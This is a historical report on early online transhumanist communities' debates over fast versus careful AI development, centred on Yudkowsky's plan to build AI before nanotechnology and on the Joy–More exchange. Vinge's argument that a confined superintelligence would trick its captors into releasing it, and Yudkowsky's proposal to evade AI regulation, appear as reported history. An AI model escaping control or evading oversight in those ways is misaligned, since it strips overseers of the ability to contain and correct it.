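# How early online communities framed AI safety as careful versus fast development

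## The mailing lists, their members and their vocabulary

From the mid-1990s until about 2012, a few hundred people on English-language mailing lists and blogs argued over whether humanity should develop smarter-than-human machines as fast as possible or proceed carefully. At first, many thought speed was the careful choice because they expected artificial intelligence (AI) to arrive in time to prevent disasters from other technologies, especially machines that could build things atom by atom. Others came to see a badly designed AI as the main danger, and some people moved from one view to the other in messages that anyone can still read. Several participants later founded research institutes and AI companies.

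### The lists and blogs

The oldest of these venues was the Extropians list, opened in 1991 by the Extropy Institute, a Californian group of mostly libertarian transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind). Its members included the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. About 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors survive from roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post about a searchable copy of the archive. AI was one interest among many. The index for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, lists 1,633 messages on subjects including cryonics, Ebola, anti-ageing treatments, a new supercomputer and the Darwin Awards.

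Members soon began to form separate lists by subject. In September 1998 a member's post, *Singularity mailing list*, recommended two new lists, one on how to achieve superintelligence and one on how to prepare for it or survive it. The following April Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 19, announced another in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999). Yudkowsky praised the Extropians for their "sparkles of concentrated future shock" but relayed three complaints: they said too little about what to do now, they had no resources to do it with, and they tolerated too many bad posts. The new list was for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Applicants needed Yudkowsky's approval, though the standards would be relaxed for any interested millionaire. The charter ruled out debate on ethics and on whether a given future was desirable in principle. Members could briefly cite an ethical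 principle against a specific proposal, but longer arguments had to go to the Extropians.

Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, lasted longer. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates SL4's first email to 6 February 2000. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* puts the start at around 2001. That must be too late, because Greg A's reply in the thread *washington post article* (2000) quotes a message that a member sent to the list on 12 March 2000.

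SL4 stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky devised to measure how radical a future a person can consider without being shocked. Someone at level zero is comfortable with the ordinary technology of the day, and someone at level one with virtual reality and hundred-year lifespans. Level two includes medical immortality and interplanetary travel; level three includes nanotechnology, human-level AI and the copying of minds into computers; and level four includes the Singularity and the end of life as people know it. In *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, the Foresight Institute invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance", and suggested that they had probably found it when the lower levels seemed boring and the higher ones flaky. People soon used the scale to describe what fascinated them, but Yudkowsky explained in *Re: META: How many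 Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* (2000) that it was supposed to measure what no longer shocked them. SL4 was thus a list for people who already accepted that superintelligence was possible.

The SL4 mailing list had moderators, who discouraged members from going over the basics again. The announcement *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, from February 2002, describes it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. According to SL4's chat page, the list's chat room had a dozen or more people present at any hour, many of them also regulars in the Extropy Institute's room. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, written some twenty years later, a participant who admits to being hazy on dates recalls that members argued a good deal over whether human-level AI would be safe or dangerous by default, and that Yudkowsky argued it would be dangerous.

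Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) commercially, ran a separate AGI list from the early 2000s. Its subscribers were more often programmers and researchers with their own designs, and they spent much more time discussing architectures than the fate of humanity.

The argument moved to blogs in November 2006, when Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality. An early version of the site lists 21 contributors, including several veterans of the Extropians list. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog where readers could vote on posts and comments. He seeded it with his Overcoming Bias posts and recruited some of its first users from SL4. At its peak LessWrong drew over 15,000 pageviews a day. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Wei Dai told the members of another list that Nick Bostrom's institute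 at Oxford sponsored the site and that Yudkowsky effectively "owned" it.

Seven people come up again and again in these venues:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky was a self-taught programmer, and from 2000 a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which he co-founded that year and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was finishing a doctorate in London in the late 1990s and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.
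- Robin Hanson held a health policy fellowship at Berkeley in 1998 and then taught economics at George Mason University. MIRI later published his long dispute with Yudkowsky over the speed of AI progress as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).
- Ben Goertzel, a mathematician, ran the AI company Webmind until it failed in 2001 and then started another, Novamente.
- Shane Legg, from New Zealand, worked for Goertzel at Webmind, took a doctorate in Switzerland on the theory of machine intelligence, and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010.
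- Hal Finney was a programmer who worked on the encryption software PGP.
- Max More, a British-born philosopher, co-founded the Extropy Institute and wrote its statement of principles.

### The vocabulary

Members seldom defined their terms for outsiders. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0*, Gordon Worley suggested that newcomers first read a FAQ on transhumanism.

This community uses "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which the future becomes very hard to predict. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a name Legg suggested to Goertzel, is a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work.

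Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to come from a seed AI, a program that starts below human level and redesigns itself to become more capable. Each improvement makes it a better designer, which helps it find the next improvement. People disagreed about how fast this would happen. In a hard takeoff, a machine goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within hours or days. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, which leaves people time to notice and correct mistakes. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for both an AI designed to be benevolent and the study of how to build one.

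The other technology that members often discussed was molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom. Drexler had popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Members hoped that it would bring cheap material abundance and very fast computers. They feared that it could be used as a weapon in a "nanowar" or produce "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control and consume everything around them.

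### Vinge's essay and the discussion of September 1998

The word "Singularity" reached the lists mainly through Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could arise: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that once minds greater than human drive progress, they can create still greater minds more quickly.

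Vinge then asked whether anyone could avoid the event or guide it. He allowed that it might never happen if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. But he argued that if it could happen, it would, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He offered no historical case for this, and the only prohibition in the passage comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

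Vinge was no more hopeful about control. Drexler had proposed to confine superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and to examine their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He thought built-in rules would fail because a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would be less able than one without them, and human competition would favour the dangerous model. The same pressure that would defeat a ban would therefore also defeat caution by any single builder. He considered human extinction one possible outcome.

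Vinge wrote that people still had some freedom to choose the starting conditions. A small nudge could have large effects, as it can in starting an avalanche, though it might not be clear which nudge was the right one. He suggested more work on intelligence amplification, the use of tools and interfaces to make people more capable. He had hoped to find this clearly safer than AI, but by the end of the essay he no longer thought so, because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition and a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder.

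In September 1998 the Extropians discussed Vinge's idea for about two weeks, with Vinge replying through Hanson. Hanson wanted to clarify the claim that progress speeds up as the processors driving it get faster, and he raised two objections. Growth had risen greatly over the past hundred thousand years although human brains had not become faster, and computers had become enormously faster over the past century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that computers might matter only beyond a threshold. On current trends, he said, their total power would overtake that of all human brains within a few decades and might later be a million times greater. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and estimated that the economy would then double perhaps every two years, which might still be slower than Vinge had in mind.

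The sharpest exchange was over an argument from Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*, first written in 1996. Yudkowsky supposed that researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. Once the researchers are themselves computers, the next doubling still takes two years of their own time, but only one calendar year because they think twice as fast. The doubling after that takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, at which point computer speed would in theory be infinite. Hanson pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in the doubling time of computer hardware. Nor would anyone expect twice as many engineers to halve it. Damien Sullivan, another member, added that engineers already used each chip to design the next. This gave exponential growth, and he saw no reason for it to become explosive.

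Yudkowsky answered that the sum was meant to illustrate positive feedback and was never a realistic scenario. He then made the much bolder claim that, with as much computing power as a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a machine with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He said the figure rested on his judgement of his own abilities.

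Vinge's reply was milder than many had expected. He defended only two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than any before. He sorted the possible futures into no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. If he had to bet, his first choice would be a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer networks. His second would be no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up, complaining that the concept seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

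The Finney message most relevant to safety answered a common argument that humans could predict nothing about a superintelligence, just as insects could predict nothing about humans. He observed that insects predict humans rather well in the respects that matter to them. Butterflies keep away from large animals, and lice and cockroaches have prospered in human company. People might likewise foresee a few simple things about minds far beyond their own. If they could foresee nothing, work on safety would have nothing to aim at. But nobody in these exchanges asked what builders should do before switching such a machine on.

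### Three questions in one

"Careful or fast" sounds like a single dispute. The people who argued over it were answering three questions, often without telling them apart:

1. Timing: how soon should AI come?
2. Order: should it come before or after other powerful technologies, such as nanotechnology or the enhancement of human intelligence?
3. Safety work: how much must builders do before they switch a system on?

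Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who fears nanowar may want AI early only so that it arrives before nanotechnology, and would lose that reason to hurry if nanotechnology were a century away. Someone else may insist on ten years of safety work but want it to start immediately.

The answers constrain each other, though. Suppose nanotechnology will arrive in year N and a team that skipped all safety work could finish an AI in year A. The team then has N − A years to spend on safety if AI is to come first. If the work takes longer, the team must cut it short or let nanotechnology arrive first. Vinge thought nobody could stop the Singularity, so he treated its timing mostly as something to forecast and looked for choices in how it came about. The charter of the Singularitarian list took "as soon as possible" for granted and excluded general discussion of whether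 that was right.

### What the archives hold

The surviving messages are good evidence of who argued what, and when, but the record has large gaps. The Extropians list at first admitted only paying members and forbade them to pass messages on, and nobody archived the early years, as Harvey Newstrom, a long-standing member, told Yudkowsky in *Re: Nextropians* (1999). About eighteen months are missing between the old archive and its successor. Some messages have impossible dates, including one from 2036. The Singularitarian list treated its posts as semi-confidential. In *Singularitarians policy* (1999), Yudkowsky was considering giving outsiders at most a weekly summary without names or proprietary ideas. Historians therefore have no access to some of the planning by the people most committed to speed.

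A larger difficulty is that an archive contains only what people wrote. The 2,000 people who posted to the Extropians list sent 65 messages each on average, and nobody knows how many subscribers sent none. Silent readers occasionally introduced themselves, as Norm Wilson did on SL4 in *JOIN: Norm Wilson* (2003) after reading the list for several years. He had found the subject through a Yahoo link about the meaning of life. Most such readers never wrote, and what they took from the arguments, or did because of them, is unknown. Even when someone who posted later ran a laboratory or gave money to one, their messages show only which ideas they had encountered and what they thought of them at the time. Showing that those ideas changed what they did requires other evidence, such as a later statement of their own.

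## The plan to build AI before nanotechnology, 1996–2000

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list, in the post *SITE* (2000), that he had put a long document online on how to reach the Singularity by 2010. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he argued that people had to build AI quickly because nanotechnology would otherwise wipe them out first. The document is the most detailed case for haste in the surviving messages and documents from these years. Yudkowsky had worked out most of the argument on the list over the previous fourteen months or so, in debates with members who thought he was wrong about the dangers, the dates or the remedy.

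### How nanotechnology became a threat

Yudkowsky was not afraid of nanotechnology at first. In November 1996 he wrote a letter, *Nanotechnology* (1996), to someone who had praised the technology in *Fortune* magazine. He presented it as the road to a "materialist Utopia" and complained only that his correspondent had overlooked intelligence enhancement, which he considered far more powerful.

By late 1998 Yudkowsky was giving "to beat the nanotechnologists" as his main reason for building AI. Billy Brown, another member, quoted him as predicting that if nuclear war did not kill everyone in 2000, grey goo would do it a few years later. Yudkowsky added that he could not even try to slow nanotechnology down, because that would only put it in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, an American company trying to develop it.

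In January 1999 Yudkowsky explained why he expected both defence and deterrence to fail. Some people at the Foresight Institute hoped for "active shields", defensive nanomachines that would destroy hostile ones. He allowed that these might stop a malfunctioning machine, but thought military designs would always beat them. He also expected no stalemate like the one nuclear weapons had produced, because nanoweapons would be more destructive, easier to develop unnoticed, better suited to a first strike and more rewarding to use. A nuclear power that saw a rival about to acquire them might attack at once. A few days later he pointed out that nobody had proposed a shield able to withstand even existing nuclear weapons.

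The one analysis Yudkowsky considered "halfway sane" was a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud argued that self-copying factories would let a country double its arsenal repeatedly at little cost. Rivals of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to start arming first, and once their forces were in close contact at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have the advantage. This supports Yudkowsky's fear of war, but the rest of the paper fits his plan badly. Gubrud wrote that no one was "even close" to building assemblers, that it would be foolish to expect a small team to do it soon, and that a serious effort would cost billions of dollars. He thought military production run by advanced AI would be destabilizing in the same way. He proposed arms control and, eventually, a shared international security system.

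In March 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He expected nanowar before 2015, but thought the most realistic date for a seed AI to reach superintelligence was 2020. Even his most optimistic date for his own AI project, which he called Elisson, was 2006, three years after the earliest date he thought a nanowar could happen.

By November Yudkowsky had dropped grey goo from the argument. He told another member, Spike Jones, that any "half-sane designer" could build systems that would not run out of control. He worried instead about deliberate use. He had been reading about the outbreak of the First World War and about Nazi Germany, and had concluded that countries in a real war use every weapon they have.

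### The argument of the plan

The case in the finished plan has four steps:

1. Nanotechnology will probably destroy humanity, most likely through war.
2. Nobody can stop people from developing it.
3. A superintelligence could prevent the destruction.
4. So people must build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrives, by 2010 and preferably by 2005.

For the first step, Yudkowsky described powerful organizations racing to develop military nanotechnology. They would keep it from everyone else and immediately use it for blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside the organizations tried to seize control. He expected most people on Earth to become casualties and saw a significant chance that nobody would survive. He admitted that he found the details hard to picture. He knew of no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how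 long the software would take to write.

Yudkowsky had defended the second step in September 1999 with a rule: "Trying to suppress a dangerous technology only inflicts more damage." A member who wrote as den Otter answered that governments had suppressed the spread of nuclear weapons, and that otherwise probably nobody would be around to discuss it. Yudkowsky then narrowed his rule, saying that suppressing a technology's creation did harm but that he was fully in favour of suppressing its spread. He thought that Zyvex, once it had nanotechnology, should conquer the world immediately so that nobody else could get it, although he doubted that it would have the resources. Den Otter replied that the surest way to prevent a technology from spreading was to hold it back for as long as possible, and suggested persuading individual scientists to leave dangerous research alone. Yudkowsky gave no historical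 example for his narrower rule in this exchange. The nuclear case shows that governments can slow the spread of a weapon, but not whether anyone could have prevented its invention.

Drexler had reasoned in a similar way years before. Anissimov's *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry* quotes a passage from a book by the journalist Ed Regis in which Drexler concluded that nanotechnology was coming whether he helped or not, so a democracy had to get it first. Yudkowsky agreed that it was coming and that it mattered who got it first, but in January 1999 he had written that humanity's main hope of survival was to build an AI quickly.

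In the plan, Yudkowsky defined his goal, the Singularity, as the existence of at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe and "take the next step into the future". Such a mind could by definition stop a nanowar, but the definition doesn't establish that it would want to. In the introduction, Yudkowsky assumed that readers already knew why a Singularity was desirable.

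The rest of the document is about speed. Yudkowsky thought no single project could afford to write a mind, so he wanted volunteers to develop a free, open-source AI architecture, as others had developed Linux. Companies would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write and debug, and their money would build an AI industry. Since the early AI would work on program code, improving it would bring it closer to improving itself. A final project would run the seed AI on rented supercomputers.

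Yudkowsky expected opposition, and he proposed that supporters resist attempts to regulate AI and evade any regulations that passed. He wanted them to keep copies of their work in several countries, be ready to move to Australia or even China, and design the project so that it could continue anonymously. Over the following ten years or so, however, he wanted to speed up stabilizing uses of AI, such as education, and avoid speeding up uses that would cause mass unemployment.

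He also planned in case nanotechnology came first. Designers could prepare self-sufficient space stations in advance, so that some people would survive away from the fighting. They could also write a seed AI too inefficient for existing computers and run it as soon as nanotechnology supplied much faster ones. He thought this was the most effective precaution, because the danger would then last only from the first nanotechnology to the first nanocomputers. After a nuclear war, survivors might find a time capsule of AI research and do better the second time.

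Much of this was soon out of date. After Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note saying that a private team would now design the seed AI and that the institute did not plan to develop it as open source.

### Current rate, no Singularity

Yudkowsky dated each technology by "current rate, no Singularity", or CRNS, to decide which one to speed up. A CRNS date is the year a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace, nobody made a special effort and none of the other technologies on the list came first. His date for uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, therefore assumed no help from nanotechnology. He was estimating how far away each technology was, not predicting that all of them would arrive on schedule.

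In the plan, he predicted nanotechnology in 2010, AI in 2020, uploading in 2040 and uploading for everyone in 2060. He based the nanotechnology date on a forecast of 2015 that *Wired* had attributed to Drexler in 1995. After adjusting for later developments, he estimated a 50% chance that nanotechnology would arrive by 2012, a 65% chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015, and a 95% chance between 2002 and 2020. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reports of breakthroughs and large new investments. He did not explain where most of the other dates came from.

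The dates mattered because Yudkowsky wanted to find the first good outcome in the sequence and bring it forward. In August 1999 he wrote that when he imagined the future without his own involvement, he got "nanowar before AI before uploading". He said that if uploading had come before AI, he would have been a big fan of uploading and treated AI as a toy. But by his estimate, AI had to gain ten years on nanotechnology, and uploading had to gain thirty. He also thought that AI was easier to invest in and speed up, and that uploading was basically impossible to bring about first.

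### Choosing between two actions

In an appendix, Yudkowsky described choosing between actions by estimating the probability of each possible future under each action, multiplying it by how good that future would be, and adding up the results. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. For another action, the chances are 20% and 45%. He gave no values for these outcomes, so the example doesn't show which action is better.

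The following calculation is this report's, not Yudkowsky's. Suppose the Singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth 0, and a world that has had neither is worth *v*. The bold action is the one with a higher chance of the Singularity and a higher chance of nanowar, and the other action is the cautious one.

| Action | Nanowar | Singularity | Neither | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.50 + 0.20*v* |
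| Cautious | 20% | 45% | 35% | 0.45 + 0.35*v* |

The cautious action is better when 0.15*v* is greater than 0.05, that is, when *v* is greater than one third. Someone who thinks ordinary human life could go on happily for centuries would set *v* well above one third and choose caution.

Yudkowsky did not think life as we know it could go on. He called it "meta-unstable" because it ends either when people blow themselves up or when they invent better minds. On this view, a world that has reached neither outcome will eventually reach one of them, and *v* is the chance that it reaches the Singularity. If that chance is 30%, the most he had given humanity in March 1999, the bold action scores slightly higher, 0.560 to 0.555. In the plan he was more pessimistic and expected the world to end in nanotechnological war if nobody intervened. That puts *v* near zero, and the bold action scores 0.50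 to 0.45.

However, instability alone is no reason to prefer the bold action. If the waiting worlds later divide between the two outcomes in the same proportions as the worlds already settled, the chance of eventually reaching the Singularity is 50/80, or about 63%, under the bold action and 45/65, or about 69%, under the cautious one. The argument for hurrying also depends on the belief that the odds get worse with time, which Yudkowsky held because nanotechnology was approaching.

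He would probably not have trusted margins this small. He wrote that he had never done such arithmetic, because it was enough to get the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten. He considered the method unsuited to the decision if small changes in the assumptions reversed the advice.

The calculation also counts every Singularity as a success. In July 1999 Yudkowsky had put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50%, saying one might as well flip a coin. He could not reconcile either possibility with the lack of alien contact. Many galaxies are far older than ours, he reasoned, so a greedy superintelligence should have reached Earth already, and a kind one should have sent help.

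If a world that waits is valuable only because it may later reach a Singularity, halving the Singularity's value halves the value of both options and does not change the choice. The choice would change if people could use the extra time to make a benevolent AI more likely. In 1999 Yudkowsky seems to have thought that extra time would help little. He treated the chance of a friendly superintelligence as more or less fixed, although in the same message he claimed to know how to program altruism into an AI. Six months earlier he had told Brown that keeping an AI sane was mostly a matter of "not doing stupid things", and that he had already written down most of the major precautions. He later came to think that designing a safe AI was very hard, and gave up this argument for speed.

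### The case for enhancing humans first

Den Otter argued with Yudkowsky for months from an openly selfish position. He considered any superintelligence other than oneself an unacceptable threat, because everyone else would be completely at its mercy. A rational person, he argued, should therefore accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself. In March 1999 he accused Yudkowsky of overrating nanotechnology and underrating superintelligence, comparing the first to "monkeys with fancy toys" and the second to God. If war threatened, he suggested, people could leave for Mars and continue research on uploading there.

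Yudkowsky answered the same day that the Mars colony could not work. He would rather face a superintelligence than ravenous goo, because only the superintelligence could turn out to be benevolent. He added that if every superintelligence was bound to be hostile, only the first person to become one would benefit, so everybody would sabotage everybody else and den Otter's own chance of winning would be tiny.

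In July den Otter proposed that everyone in an uploading project should be uploaded at the same moment, so that nobody could get ahead. Yudkowsky objected, citing his CRNS dates, which then put nanotechnology at 2015. If den Otter waited until 2060, when ordinary people could upload, he would have to prevent nanowar for 45 years and AI for 40. Den Otter replied that only the first uploads mattered, which reduced the wait to 25 years for nanowar and 20 for AI. He added that, on Yudkowsky's own dates, nanotechnology would exist for five years before AI, which was ample time to destroy civilization if it was as dangerous as Yudkowsky said. He also argued that people could hide from nanotechnology or even fight it, but could do neither against a superhuman AI, so AI left much less room for error.

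Yudkowsky hoped to close the five-year gap by speeding up AI. The remark about room for error was a more serious objection, because it concerned what happens after a mistake, regardless of dates. Yudkowsky conceded it but argued that it did not help den Otter's side. He gave den Otter at most a 1% chance of being among the first to upload, and put the chance of benevolent AI at 10% even on an extremely pessimistic view, so AI was ten times the better bet. Den Otter asked whether he would step into a machine that killed its users 90% of the time and gave the rest total bliss. Yudkowsky replied that den Otter's alternative offered only a 1% chance of success. He also thought that human minds were too messy to survive being redesigned, and that trying to delay AI would mainly increase the chance of planetary destruction before either plan succeeded.

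They disagreed about whether den Otter's route had worse odds. The 1% was den Otter's personal chance of becoming superintelligent, while the 10% was humanity's chance of getting a kind AI. Comparing the two works as an argument against someone who cares only about himself, but it is little help in judging which route is safer for everyone else.

Other members wanted to improve humans first for less selfish reasons. In a message that den Otter quoted, Max More rejected the idea that anyone needed total control and expected even very powerful beings to gain from cooperation. But he thought some of them might want to wipe people out, and that it made sense to meet them from a position of strength. He wanted to become something better rather than be replaced by it. Another member, Paul, asked why Yudkowsky's open-source methods should not apply to nanotechnology too, so that no government or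 company could develop it in secret.

### Doubts about grey goo and its date

Brown never found grey goo plausible. Brown argued that even a fairly specialized assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle and would be extremely hard for human engineers to design. Until then, Brown expected progress to come in small steps, with no group getting far ahead. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish member, likewise expected a second group to repeat any breakthrough fairly soon, helped by the knowledge that it was possible. Brown also disputed that nuclear war would end civilization. Brown thought a war fought with the weapons of 1999 would kill huge numbers of people and set industry back to its state before the Second World War for a couple of decades, but that the Singularity would still come.

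Yudkowsky replied to Sandberg that he expected the inventors to naively publish their discovery and somebody else to try to monopolize it. As for a second chance after a nuclear war, he guessed that the means to make nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet.

Lyle Burkhead, another member, thought the whole discussion was fantasy, and told the list in March 1999 that its members were as far out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. In April, Burkhead called the idea of non-biological, free-living replicators absurd, because anything that lived freely and copied itself would be biological in a general sense. Yudkowsky answered with a comic sketch, *HUMOR* (1999), in which grey goo from a Zyvex accident has eaten three major cities. Sandberg was more polite but shared some of the doubt, and asked whether anyone had checked these ideas against reality. He said that technology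 did not necessarily advance in jumps and that economics always played a part.

Yudkowsky avoided the objection that replicators would not run wild by moving from grey goo to nanowar. But Brown's point about design still applied, because an army would need working assemblers. If they were as hard to design as Brown said, the 2010 deadline was much too early.

### How the forecasts fared

No nanowar took place by 2015, but this is weak evidence against an estimate of a 30% chance of survival, because only survivors could check it. The predicted dates for the technology are a better test, and they were wrong. The kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky feared did not arrive by 2010 or 2015, or by 2020, the end of the range to which he had given a 95% probability.

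The plan mentions real milestones that impressed him: the scanning tunnelling microscope, the letters "IBM" spelled out in xenon atoms, and the first chemical bonds made by mechanical manipulation. But they turned out to be little help in predicting how soon anyone would build a factory or a weapon that way. Others made similar mistakes. In 2003 Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would come within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). It had not arrived by 2013, when the shorter period ended.

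Later assessments of nanotechnology were cautious. Kosal, in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, found that the suggested new class of weapons that would change the balance of power "remains to be realized". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, noted that universities gave atomically precise manufacturing little explicit attention and that people disagreed about whether it was feasible.

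Experiments began to move in this direction in 2025. Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, fixed specially made molecules to a silicon surface and activated them so that each presented a single carbon atom with two hydrogens, nearly the smallest possible building block, according to a team member's account in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports using such tools with a scanning tunnelling microscope to add carbon at chosen sites and to remove atoms, and describes the method as a prerequisite for atomically precise products. The team also formed bonds between carbon atoms by repeating the mechanical steps, but Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* stresses that the experiments do not amount to a molecular assembler. Most of the work took place in ultra-high vacuum at about four degrees above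 absolute zero, according to the forum summary *Teaching Atoms to Bond*, and practical manufacturing would need much faster tools that work at room temperature.

In December 2026, *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) still described the molecular nanofactory as a long-term goal. By then AI was helping with the research. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported that scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to build materials.

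Yudkowsky's dates for AI were also too early, since no seed AI had made itself superintelligent by 2010 or 2020. But his argument depended on the order in which AI and nanotechnology arrived, and nanotechnology did not come first. A team able to finish an AI in 2005 would have thought it had five years for safety work before the 2010 deadline, when it actually had more than twenty. Nick Bostrom later gave a version of the ordering argument that did not depend on a particular year.

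## The reply to Bill Joy and Creating Friendly AI, 2000–2001

In April 2000, three months after Yudkowsky announced his plan, Bill Joy, a far better-known programmer, called for the opposite policy. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In his *Wired* magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) proposed that humanity give up research into certain dangerous technologies, a policy he called relinquishment. Transhumanists replied within weeks. A year later Yudkowsky wrote a chapter arguing that neither bans nor regulation would make AI safer.

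### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy had given a short version of the essay as a talk, *Technology and humanity reach crossroads*, at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. He dated his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar a year earlier, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage about people relying on machines more and more until switching them off would amount to suicide. Kurzweil revealed on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

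Joy had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and had assumed that such machines were very far off. He changed his mind after advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that Moore's law, the steady growth in chip power, could continue for another thirty years. He had expected it to end around 2010. By 2030, he wrote, people would probably be able to build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and an intelligent robot might then be possible. He also thought the breakthrough that would allow nanotechnological assemblers was "quite likely" within twenty years, but it had not come by 2020.

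Joy's main worry was that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could copy themselves, so one could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building a nuclear weapon had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected that individuals or small groups could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, and nobody made money by publicizing the dangers.

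Joy considered two other solutions. Some people proposed leaving Earth, but he asked who would be responsible for those left behind, and suspected that the emigrants would take their problems with them. Others hoped active shields would protect the biosphere, but Joy thought the shields might attack it instead, much as an immune system can attack the body. That left relinquishment, which he defined as limiting development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

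Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. The weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue nations and terrorists could then easily have copied them, so the country was safer without them. International conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check for the new technologies, which have no clear line between military and commercial uses. Inspectors would need unprecedented access, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would have to report violations even if it ruined their careers.

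The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention but continued a large secret weapons programme. The signatories also gave up only biological weapons, while Joy was asking people to give up knowledge they wanted for medicine and industry.

### Max More's reply and the Proactionary Principle

Max More replied to Bill Joy on 7 May 2000 in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He complained that Joy had not read the people who had spent years on these problems, and argued that relinquishment could not work and would be wrong even if it could.

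On the first point, More wrote that six billion people would never agree to do without technologies that offered them wealth, health and military power. He added that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. Den Otter had cited the same history to Yudkowsky as proof that suppression worked.

More also argued that a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should develop it faster while working on defences. He did accept what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment, in which developers avoid particular dangerous designs when safer ones exist. Drexler, for example, had recommended nanomachines that stop working without an ingredient that is rare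 in nature. But More expected careless or hostile developers to ignore such rules.

More's second objection was that waiting would do harm. Billions of people were ill or hungry, and everyone was ageing, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity". He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous possible loss makes almost any precaution seem justified. Relinquishment would be the right choice if it greatly reduced the risk of extinction and required little sacrifice, but he thought neither was true. He also wrote that, even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice for someone who valued knowledge and progress, a disagreement that evidence about whether bans work could not have settled.

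More said little about AI. The prospect of it seemed to him to recede with every step forward. He hoped people would absorb each advance into their bodies and organizations, so that humans and machines never became opposing sides. He granted that the danger of a runaway, unfriendly AI needed more thought.

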